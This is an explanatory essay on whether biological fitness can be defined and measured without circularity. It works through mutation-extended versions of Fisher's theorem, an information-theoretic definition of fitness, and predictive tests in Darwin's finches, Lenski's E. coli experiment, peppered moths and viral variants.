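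Abrams argues that underlying fitness is a cause by pointing to computer simulations in which geneticists set fitness values, run thousands of populations and compare the results with real data. Changing the values changes how likely each history is. This is weak evidence on its own, because changing a number that a program multiplies by will usually change the results, whatever the number represents. Nobody can adjust fitness directly in a wood, but a biologist can paint moths' wings, scrub soot off bark or keep birds out with nets. If the dark moths' advantage then disappears, she has found a cause that she can describe without the word "fitness".

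### The parent as a control

When a bacterium copies itself with a single error, the result is close to such an experiment. The parent has the same genes apart from the error and lives in the same place, so its success indicates how the offspring would have done without the mutation. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, uses this comparison to define the effect of a mutation on one offspring as the offspring's fitness minus its parent's, with both measured over the same period from the offspring's birth. Averaging over many such pairs gives the effect of the mutation in that genetic background and environment.

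His main result adds mutation to Fisher's theorem:

*change in mean fitness = variance / mean + (average of w × τ) / mean*

Here *w* is the fitness of a parent type and *τ* is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of its offspring, counting unmutated offspring as zero. In the earlier example of Fisher's theorem, 100 As left 1 offspring each and 100 Bs left 2, and mean fitness rose by 0.167 from 1.5. Now suppose that a tenth of B's offspring mutate into A. Each of these loses 1 unit of fitness, so *τ* is −0.1 for B and 0 for A. The average of *w* × *τ* is −0.1, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives −0.067. The mean should therefore rise by only 0.1, to 1.6. A direct count gives the same result, since the next generation has 120 As and 180 Bs.

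The mutation term has a causal meaning only under certain assumptions. One is that mutations occur regardless of whether they help. Ordinary copying errors come close to this, but stressed bacteria often mutate ten to a hundred times as fast, so someone comparing mutants with non-mutants might blame the mutations for damage caused by the stress. Another is that a mutation in one organism does not affect the fitness of others. Iacovacci sorts definitions of fitness by whether they allow this.

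| Definition of fitness | Can one organism change without affecting another's fitness? |
|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to reproduce | Yes, if it depends only on the organism's own genes and the outside environment |
| Expected number of offspring | Yes, if other organisms' traits and numbers make no difference |
| Growth rate of a type | Yes, in a fixed environment without crowding |
| Geometric mean over good and bad years | Yes |
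| Expected offspring when success depends on how common each type is | No |
| Growth rate of a rare mutant among established residents | No |
| Own offspring plus effects on relatives | No |
| Payoff from contests with others | No |
| Success that depends on the make-up of a group | No |

For the definitions marked "yes", a biologist can use a simple comparison of averages to work out what would happen if one trait in one organism were different. For the others, she also has to specify what the rest of the population is like. That doesn't mean the trait has no causal effect. Vaccines prevent measles, even though one person's vaccination also changes other people's chances of catching it. Iacovacci likewise recommends statistical methods designed for cases where one individual's treatment affects another.

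Gillespie's value for a small, crowded wood would also belong among the "no" entries, since one moth's brood competes with all the others. Iacovacci's theory doesn't cover that case, because he derives his result for an infinite population of asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, where *variance / N* is zero and there is no drift.

### Another reading of "because it was fitter"

According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, some philosophers think the statistical reading dissolves the problem of defining fitness without making the theory trivial. It does answer one version of the circularity objection, that an outcome can't cause itself, because defenders of the statistical reading don't treat fitness as a cause.

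Those who hold that fitness causes nothing still have to explain what "because" means in "it spread because it was fitter". *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* compares explanations by selection with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's explanation of reversion, the tendency of very tall parents to have children closer to average height. If the heights of parents and children vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, parents who are 10 centimetres above average will have children about 5 centimetres above it. The statistics explain the pattern, and no force has to pull the children back. On this reading, "it spread because it was fitter" means that, given the types' growth rates, we should have expected it to increase.

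Saying that the fitter type grew faster is circular if fitness is calculated from that same growth, even if we call fitness a statistic. If fitness is calculated from earlier growth, the statement is a forecast that could turn out wrong, but it still doesn't explain why one type grew faster.

Matthen and Ariew look for the missing empirical content in the conditions under which selection takes place. They accept that the bare principle is a mathematical truth, and they argue that evolution can't be explained just by adding the usual defence, that some heritable traits do give an advantage. Darwin assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits. When parents pair at random, blending halves the variance every generation, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten. As Fisher showed, selection would then run out of variation unless mutation were implausibly frequent or new variation arose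 in some directed way. An explanation therefore has to include particulate inheritance, the empirical discovery that organisms pass down genes unchanged.

Matthen and Ariew treat sickle-cell anaemia similarly. The gene causes severe illness in people who inherit two copies, but one copy protects against malaria. To understand why selection hasn't eliminated the gene, they compare its prospects with what those would be without malaria, or without sexual reproduction. This is very close to asking what would happen if someone intervened, which is how Otsuka and colleagues identify causes. The two sides disagree about whether to call fitness a cause, but both would look for the explanation in malaria and the way genes pass from parents to children.

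A better causal reading of the sentence about the moths is that dark wings hid them from birds, and that fewer would have survived with pale wings. This explanation is not circular, and its truth does not depend on what philosophers decide about fitness. The statistical view offers less help in finding such explanations. Matthen and Ariew doubt that anyone can add up the effects of different traits, and they suggest that biologists may have to estimate fitness by census. Biologists can sometimes avoid this by multiplying separately measured risks, as with cold and wolves, but otherwise they have only measures based on earlier outcomes.

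## Fitness as how well a type anticipates its environment

A census gives a type a single growth rate, which combines the effects of all the conditions during the count. In *Redefining Fitness* (2025, since revised), Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp propose separating those conditions. They find three faults in defining fitness as relative reproductive success. First, the definition is circular. Second, it doesn't distinguish fitness from luck, so a well-camouflaged butterfly has a fitness of zero if a bird happens to eat it before it breeds. Third, it can't be used to predict when the same type will do well again. They acknowledge that the propensity view already solves the problem of luck, so the other two faults matter more here.

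Their new definition is

*w = α(e) × p(e|s)*

Here *w* is the number of offspring per individual that type *s* leaves when the environment is in state *e*. *p(e|s)* is the probability that the type in effect assigns to that state, and *α(e)* is a payoff that depends on the state but is the same for every type. A plant can "assign" a probability in this sense without having beliefs.

### Seeds for wet years and dry years

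*The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2005) models annual organisms that commit early in development to one of two forms and survive only if their form suits the year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant makes some seeds suited to wet years and some suited to dry ones. A seed that matches the year leaves 2 seeds, a mismatched seed leaves none, and each year has a 0.8 chance of being wet.

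Type X makes 80 per cent of its seeds for wet years and the rest for dry years, while type Y makes half for each. A seed suited to the year leaves two seeds and any other seed leaves none, so the payoff *α* is 2 in both states. A hundred X seeds therefore leave 160 after a wet year and 40 after a dry one, while a hundred Y seeds leave 100 either way. The term *p(e|s)* is the fraction of a type's seeds suited to that kind of year. X's mix of seeds corresponds to a 0.8 chance of a wet year, and Y's to a 0.5 chance.

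### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. We multiply the old probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis (its likelihood), then divide by the average likelihood across all the hypotheses. For example, two forecasters put the chance of a wet year at 80 and 50 per cent, and we trust them equally at first. If the year is wet, our confidence in the first should become 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65, or about 61.5 per cent.

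The share recursion does the same to a population. Putting the new definition into it gives

*new share = old share × α(e) p(e|s) / [α(e) × average p(e|s)]*

The payoff cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule with shares in place of probabilities. If X and Y start with equal numbers, X has 160 of every 260 seeds after a wet year, again 61.5 per cent, and 40 of every 140 after a dry year, or 28.6 per cent. Bettencourt and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Harper with first proving this correspondence, and say they aim to apply it.

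### Growth, unpredictability and shortfall

Each generation multiplies a type's numbers by *α(e) p(e|s)*, so the logarithms of these factors add up. Over a long run, state *e* turns up in a fraction *p(e)* of generations, where *p(e)* is its true probability. Average growth per generation, on the logarithmic scale, is then the average of ln *α(e)* plus the sum of *p(e)* ln *p(e|s)* over all the states. Adding and subtracting the sum of *p(e)* ln *p(e)* splits this into three terms:

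*growth = ln α − H − D*

- *ln α* is the average logarithm of the payoff. In the seed example it is ln 2, or 0.693, which is how fast a plant would grow if it made only matching seeds every year.
- *H = −Σ p(e) ln p(e)* is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It would be zero if every year were wet, and it is 0.500 here.
- *D = Σ p(e) ln [p(e) / p(e|s)]* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the type's implied probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.

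Only *D* differs between types, so a type's *D* is how much more slowly it grows than a rival whose implied probabilities are exactly right. X's divergence is zero. Y's is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193 per generation. Over ten generations the shortfall is 1.93, so X grows relative to Y by a factor of e^1.93, about 6.9. Counting seeds gives the same result, since eight wet years and two dry ones multiply X by 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 and leave Y unchanged.

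Adding two bolder types shows how this differs from expected offspring.

| Type | Seeds for wet years | Expected offspring per seed | Divergence | Descendants per seed after 8 wet and 2 dry years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 50% | 1.00 | 0.193 | 1.0 |
| X | 80% | 1.36 | 0 | 6.9 |
| V | 95% | 1.54 | 0.140 | 1.7 |
| Z | 100% | 1.60 | infinite | 0 |

Z has the highest expected number of offspring but dies out in the first dry year. Long-run growth again depends on the geometric mean, because all the plants share the same good and bad years, but with this formula we can attribute the loss to a mix of seeds that doesn't fit the climate.

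There is about a 12 per cent chance that six or fewer of the ten years will be wet, in which case Y finishes ahead of X. *Stochastic and Information-thermodynamic Structures of Population Dynamics in Fluctuating Environment* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2017) derives general relations for the chance that an inferior strategy beats the best one over a limited period.

The definition also does better than a single past growth rate at prediction. If the climate changes so that only half the years are wet, Y's divergence falls to zero and X's rises to 0.223, so Y should gain on X about 9.3-fold in ten generations. X keeps its advantage only while more than about 66 per cent of years are wet. A botanist who had merely recorded how fast each type grew in the past would go on backing X. (The same arithmetic applies to gamblers who reinvest their winnings, and economists have a similar survival index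 for traders.)

### When mismatched seeds survive

We could read a type's implied probabilities directly from its mix of seeds only because mismatched seeds left no offspring. Suppose they leave 1 seed each instead. A type that makes only wet-year seeds now grows by a factor of 2 in wet years and 1 in dry ones. We divide these factors by their sum, 3, to get probabilities, so the type's implied chance of a wet year is two thirds, even though it makes no dry-year seeds. X's implied chance drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The all-wet type's implied chance is now closer to the true one, and the type outgrows X.

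Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same pattern in a more general version of their model. Organisms should hedge only when the probabilities fall within a middle range. Outside that range, the formula gives a negative number for one form, so organisms do best by making none of it.

The entropy term also changes meaning. When mismatched seeds die, a perfect forecast would raise X's growth from 0.193 to 0.693, a gain of exactly *H*. When they leave 1 seed each, the same forecast would raise the best type's growth by only 0.139, because a mismatch does less harm. The equation for growth still holds, but the gain from a forecast now depends on the payoffs as well as on how unpredictable the weather is.

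### Payoffs under another name

Bettencourt and colleagues claim that their definition avoids circularity because it makes fitness a property that a type has before selection acts, not a record of how much it reproduced. Their first example makes this doubtful. Each individual does one of two tasks, and the environment rewards one or the other. The payoff is 2 for a match and 1/2 for a mismatch. Bettencourt and colleagues divide both payoffs by *α* = 5/2 to get probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5.

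These payoffs are growth factors, so the probabilities are the types' growth in each state, rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling works the same way wherever the growth factors came from. In the wood with 200 moths, a biologist could set *α* for sooty bark to 1 and use this season's survival rates, 0.6 and 0.2, as the likelihoods. Bayes' rule would then return the observed dark share of 0.75, but only because the likelihoods were same-outcome measures.

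Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, had already made this criticism of the Bayesian analogy. He thought that the analogy, as it stood, offered little more than matching labels for the two theories, but left open whether someone could develop it usefully.

In the seed example, a botanist can sort a type's seeds before sowing, test in a greenhouse how each kind does with more or less water, and take the frequency of wet years from rainfall records. She then has *p(e|s)* and *p(e)* from separate observations, neither of which involves counting wild plants, and her forecast of which type will spread can fail. This is a good trait-based measure because it also gives the amount each type should lose through its mismatch with the climate. If she instead estimates the growth factors from counts in earlier wet and dry years, she has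 an earlier-outcome measure, though a better one than usual because it separates wet years from dry ones. The definition permits both of these measures as well as the circular one.

A further claim in the task example seems wrong for types that breed true. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the population comes to mirror the environment, so that if one state occurs 80 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of individuals will do the task that suits it. But each time that state occurs, the type suited to it quadruples relative to the other type, and each time the rarer state occurs, it falls to a quarter. If the two types start out equal in number, then after eight generations of the common state and two of the rare one, 4,096 individuals will do the favoured task for every one doing the other. The same error affects their broader conclusion that selection maximises mutual information, which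 here measures how much one can learn about the state of the environment from the make-up of the population. Once one type has taken over, the make-up no longer varies, so the mutual information is zero.

Their result makes more sense if individuals can switch tasks, or if each state lasts long enough for the population to adjust. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) studies populations whose members share the same genes but switch between forms at some rate. It proposes treating information and fitness as equivalent only when fitness is measured against a population whose forms are unrelated to the environment.

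### A type that does better in every state

The definition also leaves out some of the simplest cases of selection, those in which one type outgrows another in every state. A type's probabilities must add up to 1, so if we divide its growth factor in each state by the payoff *α(e)* and add up the results, the total must be 1. If type A outgrows type B in every state, A's total will be larger than B's for any values of *α(e)*, so the two totals can't both be 1. Two types with different growth factors can share the same payoffs only if each outgrows the other in at least one state.

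Sober's fast zebras therefore don't fit this account, unless speed has a drawback. They do better than slow ones where lions hunt and equally well where there are none. A gene that causes a serious disease in all conditions doesn't fit either. Many fitness functions don't correspond to any set of probabilities for environmental states, although, as Bettencourt and colleagues write, any such set defines a valid fitness function. Their supplement defines ln *α* as the average of ln *α(e)* and treats it as independent of type, but it doesn't discuss a type that grows faster in every state.

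One of their examples contains such a type. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, a defector always gets more than a cooperator would from the same partner. They treat the partner's choice as the state of the environment. Suppose a defector gets 5 from a cooperative partner and 2 from a defecting one, while a cooperator gets 3 and 1. Dividing by 7 turns the defector's payoffs into probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7, but the cooperator's become 3/7 and 1/7, which add to only 4/7. The payoffs therefore can't be probabilities that the players assign to each other's behaviour, though their analysis of the game may still hold, since it works with the logarithms of the payoffs.

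One obvious repair is to give each type its own *α*, but then a type can win through a higher payoff rather than better anticipation. The other is to invent a state that never occurs and assign the cooperator's missing 3/7 to it. The growth equation would balance again, and the cooperator's decline would be explained by its prediction of an impossible state. But the only reason to attribute that prediction to cooperators would be that they grow more slowly, which is the fact that needed explaining.

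Kobayashi and Sughiyama use the same decomposition but interpret *p(e|s)* physically, as the fraction of its resources that an organism devotes to coping with state *e*. This interpretation suits organisms that face trade-offs, such as a plant that can't put the same sugar into both deep roots and broad leaves. They argue that the decomposition is general enough as long as the organism has fewer forms than the environment has states. But extra states help only if the weaker form does better in at least one of them.

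### What the information is about

Frank supports the information view, arguing that biologists should read the equations of selection as describing how populations accumulate information about their environment. He derives a measure of the gain, which is the change in each type's share times the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, summed over all types. When the dark moths go from a half to three quarters of the population, the sum is 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.27.

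That figure would be the same if a parasite had killed the pale moths, or if a falling branch had happened to crush more of them. It would even be the same if the share of dark moths had fallen from three quarters to a half. Frank explains that information theory applies to everything because it leaves out what the information is about, and that fitness expressed in this way leaves out the organism's traits and the challenges it faces.

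His remedy is to relate the information to a measured character. If wing darkness follows a bell curve with constant spread, and selection shifts its mean slightly, the information gained is the square of the shift divided by the variance. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.01. This ties the information to a specific character, but a biologist can calculate it only after the shift, and could do the same for any other trait that changed along with wing darkness.

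## Whether fitness can be measured before the outcome in biology

Frank's measure of information can only be calculated after a shift has happened, so it can't show whether anyone can know fitness in advance. Researchers can test that by making a forecast and later comparing it with what the organisms did.

### Finches in a drought

In 1977 the rains failed on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. Peter and Rosemary Grant and their coworkers had been ringing and measuring the island's medium ground finches since 1973, so they could follow individual birds through the drought. The birds ate the small seeds first, until only large, hard seeds remained. Many finches with small beaks starved because they couldn't crack them. Stratton (2011) gives the figures in *The Evolution of Phenotypes*, a university teaching text.

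| Beak depth (mm) | Birds before the drought | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| 7.0 to 7.9 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| 8.0 to 8.9 | 186 | 10 | 5% |
| 9.0 to 9.9 | 294 | 25 | 9% |
| 10.0 to 10.9 | 186 | 43 | 23% |
| 11 and over | 30 | 9 | 30% |

As an explanation of who survived the drought, these rates are same-outcome measures. But they can also help to predict something that hadn't happened yet, the beaks of the next generation. Animal and plant breeders worked out the formula for this, and biologists call it the breeder's equation:

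*response = heritability × selection differential*

The selection differential is how far the surviving parents differ from the whole population before selection. Average beak depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors, a difference of 0.53 mm. Heritability is the share of such a difference that parents pass on. Peter Boag compared the beaks of parents and their chicks in 1976, before the drought, and the slope of his graph gives a heritability of 0.78. The next generation's average should therefore rise by 0.78 × 0.53, or 0.41 mm, to 9.72 mm. The chicks hatched in 1978 averaged 9.70 mm.

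The forecast was off by only 0.02 mm, but it depends heavily on the heritability estimate. Comparing chicks with their fathers alone gives a slope of 0.22. A father contributes only half a chick's genes, so doubling the slope gives the heritability, 0.44, and the forecast drops to 9.54 mm. However, 44 of the 223 chicks were sired by a male other than the one at the nest. Excluding those chicks raises the slope to 0.36 and the heritability to 0.72, and the forecast returns to 9.69 mm.

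The breeder's equation also takes the deaths as given. It uses the survivors' beaks to predict their chicks' beaks, but it does not predict that large-beaked birds will survive. To predict that, someone would have had to see in early 1977 that the rains were failing, work out which seeds would run out first, and measure which beaks could open the rest. All of this can be done without counting survivors, and it would be a trait-based measure of the kind Gould had in mind when he appealed to an engineer.

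### The same island thirty years later

Grant and Grant (2002), in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, repeated the test on other episodes of selection in the ground finch and a second species, the cactus finch. The correlation between ten predicted changes in beak size or shape and the observed changes was 0.83. That is a good result, but the cases were favourable. They used only episodes in which selection was statistically clear, and they left out the cactus finches after 1986 because interbreeding complicated the comparison.

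However, they concluded that nobody could have predicted the outcome over thirty years. Both species had changed markedly in average body size and beak shape by 2001. Selection acted on body size about once every three years, and in the ground finch it favoured large and small birds equally often. Selection favoured large beaks in 1977, but a biologist who projected that trend forward would soon have been wrong.

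The cactus finches' beaks changed largely through interbreeding with ground finches, which had little to do with which beaks worked best. In 1983 an El Niño brought an extraordinarily long wet season, and vines smothered the cactus bushes, the finches' main dry-season food source. More females than males died, because males dominate them socially, leaving a surplus of males. When breeding resumed in 1987, two of the 115 female ground finches paired with males of another species, and all the resulting offspring later bred with cactus finches. This brought ground finch genes into the cactus finch population, whose beaks became blunter and more than twice as variable in shape, as measured by variance. Predicting this change would have required foreseeing the weather, the vines and a few matings.

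Time-series statistics give a similar result. In *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) report that past beak measurements account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in later ones. The Grants' correlation of 0.83 corresponds to about 69 per cent, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first comes from a long series and the second from ten selected changes. Over one generation, measuring selection and heritability seems to predict change better than extending the trend does.

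### Bacteria racing their ancestors

Weather is less of a problem in a laboratory. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* under constant conditions for tens of thousands of generations. Every day, the team transfers a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples that remain alive, so they can later thaw the ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants.

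To compare an evolved type with its ancestor, a biologist mixes the two in a flask and counts each before and after they grow. A harmless genetic marker makes one type's colonies red and the other's white. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates, calculated from the logarithms of their increases. If the evolved type multiplies 150-fold and the ancestor 50-fold, the evolved type's fitness is ln 150 / ln 50, or 1.28. Abrams, who distinguishes measured fitness from the underlying fitness it estimates, notes that two of the biologists who run such experiments describe the result as reflecting a propensity to leave descendants.

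In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of such measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both, with *w* for average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* for generations:

*hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)*

*power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950*

On the first curve, fitness can never exceed about 1.70. On the second it has no ceiling, but each doubling of time eventually adds only about 7 per cent. Both curves fit the data well, so the useful test is how well each predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Wiser and colleagues refitted them to early generations only. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, the power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicts fitness out to 50,000, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicts values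 that are too low.

Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions on samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The hyperbolic curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. The bacteria actually gained 5.1 per cent. The power law underestimated the gain by about a quarter, slightly more than chance would easily explain, while the hyperbolic curve underestimated it by almost three quarters.

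This is the most successful long forecast in the biology of fitness, with length measured in generations, and it uses only earlier outcomes. Besides fitting a curve to those outcomes, Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model in which lineages with different useful mutations compete, and each new mutation helps less if the bacterium is already fit. As the model implied, populations with unusually high mutation rates improved faster.

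The curve predicts how much fitness will rise on average, but not which bacteria will carry the improvement. Lenski and colleagues could test only nine of the twelve populations, because the other three were no longer suited to the standard competition. One of those three had evolved to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that neither the ancestor nor any other population can eat. A curve fitted to average fitness would not have identified that population in advance.

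### The clones that should have lost

Predicting which lineage will win is harder, even in a flask with constant conditions. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) studied one of Lenski's populations at generation 500, when several genetically distinct groups coexisted. They already knew from later samples which group's descendants would take over. Members of that group carried mutations in the gene *topA* and in the *rbs* genes, which bacteria use to feed on ribose. The researchers called them the eventual winners and the rest the eventual losers.

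Woods and colleagues thawed two clones from each group and had them compete. All four were 13 to 23 per cent fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers. In a day, a loser multiplies 100-fold and a winner about 75-fold, so the ratio of winners to losers falls by about a quarter every day. They calculated that the winners would have died out in about another 350 generations if the gap had stayed the same. They also found no sign that the winners did better when rare, an advantage that might have prevented their extinction.

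So even an accurate measurement of present fitness would have predicted the wrong winners. Either the winning clones happened to acquire very beneficial mutations in time, or something about them made such mutations more likely to arise or more beneficial. These explanations could be distinguished only by repeating the evolution, so Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all forty evolve separately for 883 generations, roughly as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original flask.

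The first useful mutations to spread raised the fitness of the winners' descendants by an average of 1.8 percentage points more than that of the losers' descendants, but the winners' descendants were still about 4.5 per cent less fit. At the end, after each population had gained several mutations, Woods and colleagues took one clone at random from each and competed the winners' descendants against the losers'. The winners' descendants were now about 2.1 per cent fitter on average, though some of the losers' descendants beat some of the winners'.

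The reason lay partly in how mutations combine. A mutation in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many other genes, turned up in 6 of the 20 clones descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. The winners weren't simply mutating faster, since the two groups had acquired almost the same number of mutations (16 and 15) in the eight genomes that the team sequenced. When Woods and colleagues inserted the *spoT* mutation into a winner, it gave a large benefit, but it gave no significant benefit to a loser. The losers' mutation in *topA* was one position away from the winners', and when Woods and colleagues put the losers' version into the ancestor, the *spoT* mutation lost most or all of its benefit. The losers had gained an advantage sooner, but their earlier mutations kept them from benefiting much from one of the best later ones. Since only 6 of the 20 winner clones had the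 *spoT* mutation, other combinations probably mattered as well.

The experiment's short races and separate replays limit what a forecaster can learn from it. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that the races lasted only about seven generations each, so Woods and colleagues measured short-term fitness at two dates and never measured long-run fitness. To do that, they would have had to tag both groups, leave them in one flask for hundreds of generations and count the survivors, many times over. The difference matters because in a shared flask the winners had to acquire their mutations before they died out, whereas in the replays they evolved with no rivals from the other group. The replays show that the winners had better prospects if they survived long enough, but not how likely they were to survive that long.

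The other limit is hindsight. Woods and colleagues knew which clones to call winners and which mutation to test because they had seen the later generations. A biologist at generation 500 could have run the same replays without that knowledge, and the results would have given her good reason to change her prediction, but she would have needed 883 generations of evolution in forty populations to get them. Inserting the *spoT* mutation would have been quicker if she had known to try it.

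The result still gives substance to the proposal by Bourrat and colleagues that long-term fitness includes a capacity to produce useful variation. It also means that a current growth advantage is a reliable guide to later success only until the next important mutation. In the original flask, the lineage that was fitter by the best estimate lost some hundreds of generations later. Selection can even favour the capacity to produce useful variation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of another bacterium to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutates very easily and works as a reversible switch.

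### Growth without a rival

Competing two strains against each other measures fitness by observing a small sample of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Growing each strain separately and comparing the results is a more independent method. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, report that a strain's growth rate isn't enough to predict how it will do against another. Statistics based on the whole growth curve, including the delay before growth begins, do better. They also fail when one strain releases a toxin or feeds on another's waste, because neither effect appears when a strain grows alone.

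Fink and Manhart also show that two biologists can observe the same competitions and disagree about which mutant is fitter, if one measures fitness per day and the other per generation. In an invented example, mutant P doubles 6 times in a day while the normal strain beside it doubles 4 times, and mutant Q doubles 9 times while the normal strain beside it doubles 6.5 times. Q gains 2.5 doublings a day on the normal strain and P only 2, so Q is fitter per day. But P doubles 1.5 times for every doubling of the normal strain and Q only about 1.4 times, so P is fitter per generation. In simulations based on the growth of real yeast mutants, the choice between these two scales changed many mutants' rank. For a forecast, a biologist should choose the scale that matches the period she wants to predict, and choose it before she sees the outcome.

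A few measures do not include growth. Abrams mentions work by Morris and colleagues, who define the benefit of losing a redundant gene as the energy or resources the cell saves. This measure is based on a trait, and a strain that saved energy but still declined relative to its competitors would be evidence against it.

### Moths and birds

The invented wood with 200 moths represents real experiments on the peppered moth, whose dark form became common in industrial Britain. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths of both colours in a sooty wood near Birmingham and in an unpolluted one in Dorset, then recaptured as many as he could. He recovered a larger fraction of the dark moths in the first wood and of the pale moths in the second. He and others also watched birds take the more conspicuous moths from the trunks.

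Critics objected that Kettlewell had released his peppered moths by day, onto exposed trunks where they may seldom rest. Michael Majerus answered this with a larger experiment near Cambridge in the 2000s, when the bark was clean. He let moths settle overnight in more natural positions and checked in the morning which had vanished. Birds ate more of the dark moths. His colleagues published the results in 2012, after his death, and found the difference large enough to account for the dark form's rapid decline.

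Both men counted survivors, so their measures weren't strictly trait-based. But they counted moths they had put out themselves and used the result to explain a change in the wild population. The two counts could easily have disagreed. Olivia Walton and Martin Stevens came closer to a purely trait-based measure in 2018. They used photographs and a model of bird vision to work out how well each form matches lichen-covered bark, and found that the pale form matches better. They then pinned out artificial moths, and the pale ones survived longer.

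Majerus measured predation while the dark moths were already declining, so the match between his results and the wild population supports the explanation but is not a forecast. Kettlewell's experiments in two woods in the 1950s implied that dark moths would lose their advantage wherever the bark became pale again, and they did become rare after Britain cut its smoke. A forecast based only on their past growth would have been that they would remain common in industrial districts. The direction of the change could therefore be predicted from camouflage decades ahead, on the condition that the air cleared, which no experiment on moths could have predicted.

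### Flu and COVID variants

Forecasts can be tested much more often in viruses, because laboratories sequence samples constantly and the outcome is known within weeks or months. The simplest forecast extends a variant's recent growth. Suppose a variant makes up 10 per cent of samples one week and 20 per cent the next. Its odds against all other variants have gone from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the advantage holds, its share will be 36 per cent after another week and 56 per cent after two. Fink and Manhart recommend using the logarithm of these odds because it usually changes at a steady rate, while the share does not. This forecast is an earlier-outcome measure. It requires a variant that has already begun to spread, and it does not explain why the variant is spreading.

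Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a more ambitious model for influenza in 2014. They scored each strain on mutations in haemagglutinin, the surface protein that many protective antibodies attack. A strain scores higher if its antibody-binding sites differ from those of strains that people have recently caught, and lower if it has mutations elsewhere in the protein, which tend to damage it. The model predicts each strain's share in the following season by multiplying its current share by an exponential of its score. It can score a strain before the strain has grown at all, although Łuksza and Lässig used past seasons to decide how much each kind of mutation should count.

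Obermeyer and colleagues' 2022 model of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, uses mutations in another way. It estimates how much each mutation contributed to the growth of many earlier lineages, then forecasts a new lineage's growth from the mutations it carries. The forecast doesn't depend on the new lineage's own growth curve, which may not exist yet. But every number in the model comes from the past growth of other lineages, and the model contains no information about what a mutation does. It therefore can't estimate the effect of a mutation that nobody has seen before, and adding up separate effects will mislead if mutations interact as *spoT* and *topA* do in Lenski's bacteria.

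Laboratory tests can show what a mutation does. In 2024 Bernadeta Dadonaite and colleagues published measurements of thousands of mutations in the virus's spike protein, made with harmless stand-in viruses. They tested how tightly each altered spike binds the human receptor, how well it gets into cells, and how far it escapes antibodies in people's blood. Together these properties accounted for a substantial part of the differences in growth between real lineages. Of the virus measures discussed here, this one relies least on counting infections, and it also gives a reason for the spread. However, the researchers compared their measurements with growth that had already happened, which is an easier test than predicting next season's variant.

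A variant's ability to escape immunity also changes over time. The variant spreads because few people have antibodies against it, but as it spreads, more people develop them. A score measured against blood taken last winter may therefore be out of date by next winter. A moth's camouflage score goes out of date for much the same reason when the bark changes, except that the virus itself causes the change in immunity.

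Influenza seems to be the harder case. In 2021, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues studied individual flu mutations and found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was. Its position at a known antibody site, one of the most natural trait-based clues, added little, and a recent rise in its frequency was a poor sign that it would keep rising.

### When a measure beats the trend

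Predictions that extend a past trend are sometimes hard to improve on. Nosil and colleagues' other example is a Californian stick insect with striped and plain forms. Past frequencies account for about 90 per cent of the variation in later ones, against 14 per cent for the finches' beaks. Birds appear to concentrate on whichever form is common, so each form gains when it is rare and the frequencies swing back and forth regularly. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the striped form did very well when it started at 20 per cent of the population, but the results were erratic when it started at 80 per cent. The experiment shows why the past record predicts so well here, and why projecting forward from one fixed fitness for each form would go wrong.

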